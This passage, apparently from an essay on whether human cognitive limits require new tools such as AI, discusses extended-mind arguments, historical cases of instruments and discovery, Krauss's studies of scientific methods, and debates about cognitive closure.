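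Nine of the 20 people with the frame discovered the magic square. Nobody who had the same cards without the frame found even part of it, and only one in 20 of those working in their heads or with pen and paper found any visual solution. All the groups faced the same tedious sums, so tedium alone cannot explain why one group did so much better. The frame helped because it revealed part of the answer, that the numbers belong in a three-by-three grid. Dou and colleagues concluded that a restriction does not necessarily help unless it conveys something about the problem. However, nobody had shown that 20 minutes is long enough for frustration to have an effect, and the researchers could design the frame only because they already knew the solution. Finding the square was also not always enough, as one participant drew it without realising that the game was now noughts and crosses.

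Aenugu concedes that nobody has yet shown that boredom causes people to invent new representations. Napier's complaint is consistent with such a link, but countless people before him had hated multiplying long numbers without inventing logarithms. Aenugu also cites an experiment in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, failed to come up with the idea of zero by itself but learnt it quickly from a few examples. Most people also learn about zero from examples, though, and GPT-2 is too old to be much of a guide to current models. A better test would be to give similar AI systems different limits on memory or computing time and compare the abstractions they produce. For now, it is plausible that limits give people a motive to look for abstractions, but the further claim that minds without those limits would find fewer is a guess.

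### People and tools as one system

So far each tool has appeared on its own, but people rarely use one that way. Engelbart argued that the thing to improve is a whole system, made up of a person and four kinds of help:

- *artefacts*, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols;
- *language*, the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them;
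- *methodology*, the procedures and strategies with which they organise their work;
- *training*, which makes them skilled enough to use the other three.

An artefact such as a table of logarithms is useless to someone who doesn't understand logarithms or hasn't learned and practised using the table. Owning the table doesn't make an engineer better at mental arithmetic. In Engelbart's view, the greater intelligence belongs to the person and the aids together.

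A change in one part of the system can also alter the rest. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any passage the writer swept it across. This would reduce retyping, but he expected a larger benefit, because a writer who could easily rearrange a draft would set down her thoughts in any order, keep more elaborate notes and follow more complicated lines of argument. If he was right, the time a tool saves on its first task is a poor guide to how much it will eventually matter.

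Clark and Chalmers go further and argue that some tools are literally part of the mind. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside a head, we should also count it as part of the thinking when it happens outside. They first apply this to processes such as rotating a shape in Tetris, then make the bolder claim that a person's beliefs can lie outside her body.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another person, Inga, remembers the address and walks there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They point to four features of the case. Otto almost always consults the notebook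 when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts what it says, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. For most people, the internet would probably lack several of these features.

Critics can object that anyone could steal Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that alcohol or surgery could also interfere with Inga's memory. Critics may still insist that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and that he learns where the museum is by reading it.

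The argument from human limits does not depend on whether tools are part of the mind, because it concerns what people can achieve with and without particular tools. Otto needs his notebook to find the museum, whether it is part of his mind or merely something he uses. Boudry and colleagues make the same point about artefacts in general. Counting tools as part of the mind would even make premise 1 awkward to state, because every new instrument would then enlarge the mind, and nobody could list the limits of human minds without first listing all the tools people have.

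Trusting a tool automatically makes it quick to use, but it also means that errors in it can go unnoticed. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Because he trusts his notebook as completely as Otto does, he walks to the wrong street.

### Research communities as tools

Boudry and colleagues count other people among a scientist's tools, with good reason. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientists involved understand it together.

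If communities counted as cognitive tools, premise 3, that certain problems can be solved only with new cognitive tools, would rule out almost nothing. A health agency might reorganise its laboratories and then solve a problem it had failed to solve for years. If institutions are tools, the reorganisation is a new tool, and the case confirms the premise. Almost any success would confirm it, because whatever people had done differently would count as a tool. The premise would also contradict itself, because it includes the claim that more people or better institutions would not be enough.

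Not counting communities as tools avoids the contradiction, but methods still count, and almost every solution involves a method or combination of methods that is new in some respect. So Premise 3 has real content only if its supporters say which step people cannot currently manage and what kind of tool would get them past it.

They also have to show that extra people could not manage that step. Logarithm tables saved astronomers labour, but a hundred clerks could have done the same multiplications without them. Adding naked-eye observers, however, would not have made it possible to measure stellar parallax. Some problems fall between these cases. Aenugu notes that a problem may be solvable in principle with existing concepts but require more resources than anyone has, in which case a new tool may be necessary in practice.

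### Thinking with a tool and handing over the thinking

Premise 4 is that more capable AI is the tool such problems need, but some AI systems might do most of the thinking themselves. Engelbart distinguished between processes that happen entirely within a person, processes that a device carries out by itself, and composites of the two. In his example, a person writing a memo plans it, develops the content, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. She also has to decide what to do when, which he called her executive capability. A machine can produce and distribute the copies without affecting what she thinks. If it also planned and wrote the memo and left her only to sign it, it would be doing the thinking for her.

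There is no sharp boundary between tools that help people think and tools that replace their thinking, since even a pocket calculator does an entire multiplication. But Engelbart's account suggests a way to tell them apart. He assumed that a person solving a complex problem makes the key decision from her own understanding, and that everything the system does beforehand helps develop that understanding. By this standard, a tool helps her think if it leaves her able to make the key decision herself, rather than making it for her.

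The sum-to-15 game shows the difference. Dou and colleagues programmed their computer never to lose. A player who learned the magic square and one who copied the computer's moves would do equally well as long as the computer worked. If it broke down, only the first player could keep playing well. If a fault made it recommend a losing move, the first player might notice, while the second would follow it as Otto's twin followed his notebook.

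Copying may still be sensible if the copier only wants to avoid losing and the program is reliable. It might be the only option for a problem that no person could master even with the best representation. Telescopes and logarithms are poor evidence about such problems, since the people who used them still did the reasoning themselves. AlphaFold is an intermediate case, because nobody follows step by step how it predicts a protein's shape, but biologists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions.

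## What history shows about problems that waited for a tool

Premise 3, that some consequential problems can be solved only with new cognitive tools, is a claim about what would happen without those tools. We cannot rerun history without the telescope to test this, but the historical record shows when people first asked a question, who failed to answer it, and what had changed when someone succeeded.

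### A test of necessity

Suppose someone claims that a problem had to wait for a particular tool. Four questions help to check the claim.

- *Had anyone already posed the problem?* If not, nobody was waiting, and the tool may have raised the question as well as answered it.
- *Had capable people tried and failed?* If not, a lack of interest could explain the delay.
- *Did the answer come soon after the tool?* If it took another century, something else was missing too.
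- *Was there no other route?* If there was one, the tool may only have made the answer quicker or cheaper.

If a problem stayed unsolved long after the tool was invented, the tool was not enough, but it could still have been necessary. Only the check for another route directly tests whether the tool was necessary, and it is the hardest check to apply because a route that nobody took leaves no record. This check also separates hard limits, which stop progress altogether, from soft limits, which make each further step harder. Premise 3 needs hard limits, or soft limits so severe that nobody could overcome them in practice.

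We also have to name the tool before we look at the answer. Otherwise we can nearly always find some device invented shortly before the discovery.

The table applies the test to seven cases. For smallpox, cholera and germs, the tool is a microscope that can show the microbe.

| Problem | Already posed? | Capable people had failed? | Answer soon after the tool? | No other route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
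| Distance to a star | yes | yes | depends which tool | none for a real measurement |
| What stars are made of | yes | few had tried | yes | none known |
| Detecting gravitational waves | yes | yes | yes | none for direct detection |
| Preventing smallpox | yes | partly | the answer came first | there was another |
| How cholera spreads | yes | yes | the answer came without it | there was another |
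| Whether germs cause disease | rarely | few had tried | no, about 200 years | probably none |
| Longitude at sea | yes | yes | yes | two methods worked |

### Problems that needed new instruments

Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543. If he was right, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe looked for this shift with naked-eye instruments accurate to about one arcminute, saw nothing, and took that as evidence against a moving Earth. Telescopes did not settle the matter for another two centuries. Hooke mistakenly believed he had found the shift in 1669. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley discovered that stars do move by about 20 arcseconds either way during the year, but not in the months parallax would predict. They appear to move because the Earth's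 speed changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive. Bradley concluded that the parallax of the stars he had watched must be less than one arcsecond, or he would have noticed it.

The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838. He used a heliometer, a telescope with its main lens in two halves. The observer slides the halves until the images of two stars coincide, then reads the angle between the stars from a screw. For the star 61 Cygni he obtained 0.314 arcseconds, close to the modern value of 0.286. By convention this figure is half the full yearly shift, so the star moves back and forth by about 0.63 arcseconds, roughly one-hundredth of the 60 arcseconds that the eye can resolve. The distance follows directly:

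```
distance in parsecs = 1 ÷ parallax in arcseconds
                    = 1 ÷ 0.314  ≈  3.2 parsecs
                    ≈ 10.4 light-years   (1 parsec ≈ 3.26 light-years)
```

Two other astronomers, Friedrich Struve and Thomas Henderson, published parallaxes for different stars at about the same time as Bessel, using different instruments. Telescopes in general had become accurate enough to measure parallax, so success didn't depend on one design, and it probably didn't depend on Bessel himself.

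Bessel's measurement of a star's distance came about 230 years after the telescope but only nine years after his observatory acquired its heliometer, so whether the answer came soon after the tool depends on which instrument counts as the tool. His method also mattered, because he measured the star against faint neighbours, which Bradley's effect (the aberration of starlight) shifts by almost the same amount, and he chose a star that drifts quickly across the sky and was therefore probably close.

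People could also estimate a star's distance without a precise telescope, but they could not tell whether the estimate was any good. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had viewed the Sun through a hole tiny enough to make it look about as bright as Sirius, and calculated that Sirius must be nearly 28,000 times as far away as the Sun. The true figure is almost twenty times larger. Part of the error came from his assumption that Sirius gives off as much light as the Sun, which he could not check without already knowing how far away Sirius was.

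In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might work out the distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never by any means learn their chemical composition. His view was reasonable, since chemists then needed a sample. But the evidence had been available since 1814, when the optician Joseph von Fraunhofer spread sunlight into a spectrum and mapped more than 500 dark lines that nobody could explain.

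The explanation came in 1859, two years after Comte's death. The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff, working with the chemist Robert Bunsen, showed that a hot gas absorbs the same wavelengths of light that it gives off. Sodium in a flame produces a pair of bright yellow lines, and sunlight has a pair of dark lines in the same place, so the Sun's outer layers must contain sodium vapour. In 1860 Kirchhoff and Bunsen published their method for identifying elements, and by 1864 two observers in London had used it to find iron, sodium and other familiar elements in bright stars.

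The spectroscope was little more than a prism, a slit and a small telescope, all of which Fraunhofer had owned. The new part was the rule that connects spectral lines to elements, together with a laboratory catalogue of which lines belong to which element. Even then, astronomers could tell which elements were present in stars but not in what amounts. Cecilia Payne needed a new theory of how heat affects atoms to work out in 1925 that stars consist mostly of hydrogen.

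Gravitational waves are the cleanest case. In 1916 Albert Einstein predicted that accelerating masses send out ripples that stretch and squeeze space. The American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them in 1969 with large metal cylinders, but nobody else could reproduce his result. On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an observatory in the United States, recorded waves from a pair of colliding black holes. Each detector compares the lengths of two arms, both four kilometres long, by sending laser light along them. At its strongest the wave changed the length by about one part in 10²¹:

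4,000 metres × 10⁻²¹ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres

That is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, a study of how scientific instruments originate, writes that LIGO can measure a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's width. An earlier version of the observatory ran for years and found nothing, but the improved one recorded its first signal within days of starting up.

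Whether gravitational-wave research had to wait for LIGO depends on the question. By the end of the 1970s, radio astronomers had found that two stars orbiting each other were drawing together at the rate expected if they were losing energy to gravitational waves. This was strong evidence that the waves exist, decades before LIGO detected any directly.

LIGO also took more than a thousand scientists and over a billion dollars, so this new tool did not remove the need for extra people and effort.

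### Answers without the expected instrument

The English physician Edward Jenner found a way to prevent smallpox before anyone could see what caused it. He relied on a country belief that people who had caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. In May 1796 he scratched material from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. In July he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and Phipps stayed well. Jenner could test the belief this way because doctors already infected people with smallpox on purpose, aiming for a mild case that would protect them. That practice worked but sometimes killed the patient.

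Jenner discovered the smallpox vaccine well over a century before the electron microscope gave anyone a clear view of the virus. Others could check that the vaccine worked, though neither they nor Jenner understood why. The vaccine was a treatment, not a cognitive tool, and he needed no new way of detecting or calculating anything to discover it. Eradication also required a long campaign to deliver the vaccine and trace the remaining cases, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated only in 1980.

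The English physician John Snow worked out how cholera spreads without identifying the microbe. During the London epidemic of 1854 he compared customers of two water companies whose pipes ran down the same streets. One company took its water from the Thames among the city's sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream two years before. These are his figures for the first seven weeks:

| Water company | Houses supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
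|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall (sewage-polluted water) | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth (water from upstream) | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |

The death rate was more than eight times higher in houses with the polluted water supply. Since neighbours in similar houses often had different suppliers, poverty or bad air could hardly explain the difference.

Snow depended on a government office that had registered deaths in England since 1837. From its lists, he learned where people had died of cholera. He and an assistant then went door to door to find out who supplied the water, using a simple chemical test for salt where the residents didn't know.

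A supporter of premise 3 can reply that Snow's comparison was itself a cognitive tool. Krauss does list such comparisons among scientific methods, as "quasi-experimental methods", and cites Snow's book. But the tool was not new, since the naval surgeon James Lind had compared treatments for scurvy in similar groups of sailors in 1747. Snow needed good records, a lucky arrangement of water pipes and a lot of walking.

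In the same year, the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini saw the cholera bacterium through a microscope and published a description of it. Few people noticed, and the German physician Robert Koch had to identify it again in the 1880s. The microscope gave Pacini the answer to one question, but it did not settle how the disease spread or persuade anyone to clean the water.

The longer history of the microscope is similar. The Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described bacteria in 1676. For most of the next two centuries, few people asked whether bacteria caused disease, and those who did had no good way to separate one kind from another. In 1876, Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. He had better lenses and had learnt to grow the bacterium outside an animal's body.

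The microscope may still have been necessary despite those extra techniques, but they make the general claim about tools harder to test. Supporters can credit an instrument when a discovery follows it quickly, and say that another tool was still missing when the discovery takes 200 years. Both explanations may be true, but because the claim fits any delay, it can't be used to predict how long the next one will be.

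### Two solutions to the longitude problem

Sailors in 1700 could find how far north or south they were from the height of the Sun, but not how far east or west. For that they needed to compare local time with the time at a known port. The Earth turns through 15 degrees an hour, so an error of two minutes in the port's time puts a ship half a degree out, about 30 nautical miles at the equator. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. On a six-week voyage, a clock would have to keep time to within:

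120 seconds ÷ 42 days ≈ 3 seconds a day

Isaac Newton told Parliament that nobody had made a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea, because of the ship's motion and changes in temperature. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, eventually made one. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper was out by about 39 seconds after seven weeks, a third of the permitted error.

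Astronomers had meanwhile solved the problem in another way. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so it can serve as the hand of a clock. A navigator measured the angle between the Moon and a star, then looked up the time at which observers in Greenwich would have seen the same angle. The Moon takes about two minutes to move one arcminute, so he had to measure the angle to within about one arcminute from a rolling deck. New sighting instruments made this possible, and the German astronomer Tobias Mayer supplied accurate enough tables of the Moon's motion. From 1767 an official almanac cut the calculation from about four hours to half an hour. Many captains used this method for decades because good clocks were expensive.

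The longitude case supports the claim that the problem needed new tools, since both solutions depended on them. It counts against insisting in advance on one particular tool. Parliament's prize gave people a reason to build the clock, and state-funded observatories provided much of the data for the tables, so it is also hard to describe the case as tools succeeding where institutions failed.

### Krauss's survey of major discoveries

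Seven cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and someone could easily choose seven that suggest the opposite. People have argued for decades that tools drive science. In *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, Jogalekar (2010) draws on the physicist Freeman Dyson and the Harvard scholar Peter Galison to argue against the view, popularly associated with Thomas Kuhn, that science advances mainly through new concepts. He points out that molecular biology grew out of X-ray diffraction and nuclear magnetic resonance, techniques for working out the structure of molecules, and concludes that science needs both ideas and tools.

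Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, makes a much stronger claim based on far more cases. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) concludes that sophisticated methods and instruments are "a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science". He examined the main publication for each of 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 came from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He classed all 761 as using a sophisticated method or instrument, and 62% used statistical methods. Only 71% combined observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, the usual textbook definition of the scientific method.

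Krauss (2025) later extended the claim to whole disciplines. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, he traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that they consistently emerged through a new method or tool. About a quarter of the fields are defined by the tool itself, such as laser physics or X-ray crystallography. The finding is guaranteed for these, because nobody could have founded laser physics without lasers.

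Another of his papers, *Predictable serendipity* (2026), covers accidental scientific discoveries. Scientists reported a moment of luck in about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries, and Krauss argues that the real cause was usually the first use of a powerful new tool. An improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a discharge tube led to X-rays. He may well be right, but accidental discoveries are poor evidence for premise 3. Someone who stumbles on an answer was usually not looking for it, so these cases tend to fail the first check in the test. They suggest that new tools turn up new things, but they don't show that old problems had been waiting for those tools.

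In *Discovery tools*, Krauss turns to where the tools came from. He counts 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries as methods or instruments and looks closely at ten tools that other prizewinners have used most:

| Tool | Year | Cost of first version, 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | under $1,000 |
| Centrifuge | 1924 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Modern statistics | 1925 | under $1,000 |
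| Particle accelerator | 1929 | about $467 |
| Electrophoresis (separates molecules by their charge) | 1930 | under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | about $2,800 |
| Partition chromatography (separates mixtures) | 1941 | under $1,000 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | 1946 | about $7,400 |
| Maser, which led to the laser | 1954 | about $5,900 |
| Polymerase chain reaction, or PCR (copies DNA) | 1985 | under $1,000 |

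Most of the inventors had run into the limits of an earlier instrument. Theodor Svedberg built his centrifuge because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope, and his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the centrifuge did not separate proteins well enough. The inventors were 34 years old on average, half were not yet professors, and most worked alone.

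The costs are striking, though they seem to cover only materials, not salaries or laboratories, and later versions cost far more. With only ten tools, some of the other patterns could also be due to chance. Krauss stresses that eight of the ten had inventors with training in more than one field, compared with 54% for other Nobel discoveries. If the rate for toolmakers were also 54%, a random group of ten would include eight or more such cases about one time in eleven.

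Cheap tools from small teams also weaken the contrast in premise 3. If one person with a few hundred dollars of equipment could build the tool, it may have been missing mainly because nobody was working on it, and more people might have produced it sooner. Krauss himself sees better institutions as a way to get better tools. He recommends moving a much larger share of researchers to tool-building and setting up special laboratories for it, citing the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and Bell Labs in the United States, which he regards as the two most productive sources of new methods in the history of science.

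### Why use does not prove necessity

Krauss's figure of 100% depends heavily on his definition. He counts anything systematic and widely applicable that extends our senses or our thinking, including mathematics. He can therefore include the 6% of discoveries that involved neither observation nor experiment, such as Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes. Under this definition, it is hard to imagine a discovery in modern physics or economics that would not count. To support premise 3, the count would need to separate new tools from old ones, because a physicist who uses calculus today doesn't have to wait for its invention.

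The sample also contains only successes. If 62% of great discoveries used statistics, we would still need to know how many undistinguished studies used it to learn whether it made the difference. If that figure were also 62%, statistics would not help explain why some studies succeeded. Krauss's *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* has the same problem, which affects its finding that scientists have abandoned only about 1% of major discoveries and none of the major methods. Books about the hundred greatest discoveries leave out most ideas that turned out to be wrong, so we should expect a low figure.

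Even a tool that every successful researcher used might not have been necessary. Almost all scientists now write their papers on computers, but they could write them by hand. Krauss's ten tools differ in how necessary they were. Visible light cannot show details much smaller than about 200 nanometres, so biologists who wanted pictures of most viruses faced a hard limit until they had something like the electron microscope. PCR removed a soft limit, since biologists could already copy DNA by growing it inside bacteria, and Krauss says its inventor, Kary Mullis, aimed to make the work faster and more efficient. The maser did not solve a problem that already needed a tool, because Charles Townes built it without a specific use in mind.

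Krauss concedes part of the objection about successes when he notes that we see only the methods that get published. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026), Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann go some way towards correcting for this. They trained a program to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method, and applied it to more than three million articles. The share of such papers doubled from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, with the sharpest rise around 1990, when cheap computers were spreading through laboratories. The sample includes obscure work as well as famous work, and methods papers made up between 30% and 50% at every level, from the most cited 1% to the least cited 1%. Scientists put a great deal of effort into new methods, but many of those methods attract hardly any attention.

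Little has been published so far on the necessity claim itself. Krauss collected his findings in a book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), and his page for it quotes warm praise from a review in Nature. The page also lists a review in Scientometrics by Lutz Bornmann, one of Krauss's co-authors on the study of methods papers, so that review is not fully independent.

### What the record predicts about open problems

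The historical cases support a modest version of premise 3. Some problems could not be solved until a tool existed, and physics explains why for parallax and gravitational waves, which both required tools for measurement. Nine of Krauss's ten central tools also act on physical material, by separating it, copying it, probing it or making it visible. Only modern statistics is mainly an aid to reasoning. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that people have needed new instruments than that they have needed something to think for them.

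It offers less help with problems that are still open. Krauss believes that anyone who follows new tools can predict where and when discoveries will come next. A powerful new instrument plausibly makes some kinds of discovery more likely. But his forecast starts from an existing tool, whereas premise 3 is that an unsolved problem remains unsolved for lack of a tool. He also gives no dates by which we could judge his suggestions for promising combinations, such as chromatography with machine learning.

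For an open problem, we can check whether people have posed it and whether capable people have failed to solve it, but not how soon the answer will follow a tool, and we can rarely rule out another route. In 1850 the composition of the stars and the spread of cholera were both unsolved, and Comte had declared the first permanently out of reach. Within ten years Kirchhoff and Bunsen had used a spectroscope to open the way to the first, and Snow had largely solved the second with death records and a list of water customers. Nobody could have told from the failures up to 1850 which problem needed a new instrument.

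People have better predicted whether a problem needed a new tool when they could calculate the gap between what it required and what they could already do. After Bradley's work, astronomers knew that they had to measure angles smaller than an arcsecond. The physicists who designed LIGO knew roughly how faint a signal to expect before they built it. Gaps in reasoning can seldom be calculated this way. One exception is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Before a computer helped to prove it in 1976, mathematicians could estimate that a proof would involve checking thousands of cases. Without a comparable estimate, a long record of failure on an important problem may reflect a missing tool, but it may also reflect a missing idea, poor records or too few people looking in the right place.

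## Whether some answers are closed to human minds for good

Premise 3 of the argument from human limits assumes that some new cognitive tool would be enough. That assumption is false for any question to which people are cognitively closed, as dogs are to questions about prime numbers. Several philosophers think people face at least a few such questions. Their critic Owen Flanagan disparagingly named them the "new mysterians".

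### The case for closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. He expects that whatever equips people to learn languages and do physics likewise rules out other ways of thinking. A mystery for one species may be easy for another. Rats cannot learn a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however much training they get, and a differently built intelligence might likewise wonder why humans miss something obvious.

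The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more broadly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any finite mind has a built-in structure, which determines what it can represent. There are therefore bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted by Boudry and colleagues). His argument doesn't depend on evolution, so if he was right, an artificial mind would have blind spots too, though perhaps not the same ones.

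The philosopher Colin McGinn named this condition "cognitive closure" and gave it its usual definition. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he says that a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. He illustrates this with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why. But it could never form the concept of a molecule, so it would never understand the ordinary explanation.

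McGinn thinks that the explanation of consciousness is permanently closed to human minds. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why brains have experiences, and looks for a way people could form a concept of it.

- *Looking inward* reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
- *Looking at the brain* reveals its shape, colour and cells, but not anybody's experiences.
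- *Inferring something unseen* works for molecules, because people can think of them as very small objects. But this method only extends what people already perceive, and to explain physical observations they never need more than further physical concepts.

He later conjectured that this happens because people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This works for a liquid, whose flow we can explain by molecules sliding past one another. He thinks it fails for consciousness, because experiences do not seem to be made of smaller pieces of brain activity the way a liquid is made of molecules.

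McGinn's account of how people form concepts looks too narrow. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, points out that physicists did not arrive at energy, or at the quantum property called spin, by imagining smaller versions of visible things. McGinn accepts that physicists have moved beyond everyday ideas of matter, and linguists beyond everyday ideas of language. Pérez therefore asks him to show why nobody could do the same for the mind. McGinn can cite the long record of failure, but he himself calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

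### The argument from animals

McGinn's argument concerns one question. Mysterians have a more general argument, which does not depend on anything special about consciousness:

1. Some truths are closed to dogs, such as truths about prime numbers.
2. They are closed because a dog's mind is an evolved organ, with particular abilities and limits.
3. Human minds are evolved organs too.
4. So some truths are probably closed to human beings.

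Few people would deny the first step, but it describes only what an animal can do without tools. Chomsky notes that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with sophisticated instruments. In navigation, as in flight, inborn limits did not determine what people could do.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel disputed the second step. They argued that dogs cannot grasp truths about prime numbers because they cannot understand the questions, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Kriegel (2003) held that understanding a question requires understanding its possible answers, so people can formulate an answer to any question they can ask. Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, appealed to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. One volume must contain the best account of free will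 in under 500 pages of short English sentences. Dennett asked why people who can understand all those sentences could not understand the solution.

Dennett's library argument proves less than it seems to. Even the best account in English might be inadequate, as mysterians believe. Students can also follow every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the comparison with animals by separating two reasons for closure. Sometimes an animal cannot grasp a property because it cannot understand questions about it. Demircioglu calls this linguistic closure and concedes that human language may remove it. In other cases the animal could not grasp the property even if it understood the question, and the argument can rest on those. Dennett himself gives this some support, because he accepted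 that a chimpanzee may readily grasp what a dog cannot. Neither animal asks questions in words, so a lack of language cannot be the whole explanation.

It also takes very little to understand a question. Demircioglu notes that anyone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has understood a question about space-time. McGinn makes a similar point about children, who often see that something needs explaining well before they could follow the explanation. Children grow up, so their case shows only that a mind can understand a question before it can understand the answer, but that is enough to cast doubt on Kriegel's general rule.

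People draw opposite conclusions from the third step. The psychologist Steven Pinker reasons that natural selection tends not to produce abilities that survival doesn't require, so our ancestors would not have evolved the brainpower to understand the universe. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues in reply that intelligence could evolve only in a world that intelligent creatures can understand. But creatures can survive by understanding food, predators and one another without understanding stars. Pinker's reasoning explains why nobody is born with a gift for quantum physics, but it underestimates what people can learn, since they learnt quantum physics anyway.

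Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is modest. Demircioglu likens it to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they are lit by the Sun and have moons. Such a comparison can make a possibility worth taking seriously. But the argument doesn't identify any truth that people cannot reach, so it cannot establish premise 2, that some consequential problems are beyond present tools.

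### Having a theory and making sense of it

When mysterians say that people will never understand consciousness, they could mean that people will never have the correct theory, or that people might have it and find that it makes no sense to them. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access, the ability to build an accurate theory or model of some part of the world, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that theory.

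They illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. People can't picture one, but they can work out what it is like from simpler shapes. Copying a line and joining each end to its copy makes a square. Copying a square and joining each corner to its copy makes a cube, and doing the same with a cube makes a tesseract.

| Shape | Dimensions | Corners | Edges | Square faces |
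|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Square | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cube | 3 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Tesseract | 4 | 16 | 32 | 24 |

Each step doubles the corners. It also doubles the edges and adds one for every old corner, so the tesseract has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The faces double too, with one added for every old edge, which makes 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 faces. A reader who has followed this knows several facts about an object she cannot imagine.

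Quantum mechanics is like this throughout. It gives each route that a particle of light can take a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. To find the chance that the particle arrives, physicists add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the total. In one standard arrangement of mirrors, two routes lead to a detector, with amplitudes of ½ and −½:

```
only the first route open     (½)²      =  ¼
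only the second route open    (−½)²     =  ¼
both routes open              (½ − ½)²  =  0
```

Experiments confirm that a quarter of the light reaches this detector when only one route is open, and none when both are. The arithmetic is easy, but it is very hard to grasp intuitively that opening a second route should stop the light from arriving.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of inferring cognitive closure from psychological closure. McGinn concludes that the correct theory of consciousness is out of reach, but much of his evidence is that the subject is bewildering. Bewilderment is a poor guide to whether a theory is within reach. People found it natural to think that the Sun circles the Earth, which is false, and they find quantum mechanics baffling, though its predictions are extremely accurate. Marzęda (2021) likewise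 concludes that the problem of mysterianism rests on an equivocation.

That criticism works against McGinn's appeals to bewilderment, but less well against his 1989 argument, which also tries to show that people have no way of forming the concept they need. To defeat that argument, a critic has to show, as Pérez tries to, that people have other ways of forming concepts.

Mysterians can also say that they want more than an accurate theory. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn lists among his principles that understanding a theory is not the same as understanding what it is about. Chomsky gives a historical example. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought that they understood something when they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space with nothing pushing, and Newton himself thought the idea absurd. Physicists eventually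 stopped trying to make sense of the world itself and settled for theories they could understand. On this view, people have grown used to gravity but have never understood it.

Chomsky may well be right, but the lower standard was enough for people to predict eclipses and send spacecraft to other planets. If closure affects only imaginative understanding, people can still find, test and use answers.

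The limits of imagination may also shift. An experienced physicist can often tell what a quantum calculation should give before doing it, while a beginner has to trust the mathematics. Boudry and colleagues credit metaphors with much of this progress, because one metaphor can build on another. Newton explained the motion of a planet by comparing it to a cannonball fired so fast from a mountain top that it never lands. Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing its electrons to planets. His picture was wrong in important ways, but students could start from it and correct it.

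### Walls and swamps

Mysterians usually imagine a hard limit, as if inquiry will run into a wall. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is more likely, and compare it to sinking into a swamp.

A soft limit can effectively halt progress even if it puts no answer strictly out of reach. If every advance took twice as much effort as the one before, the thirty-first would take about a billion times as much as the first.

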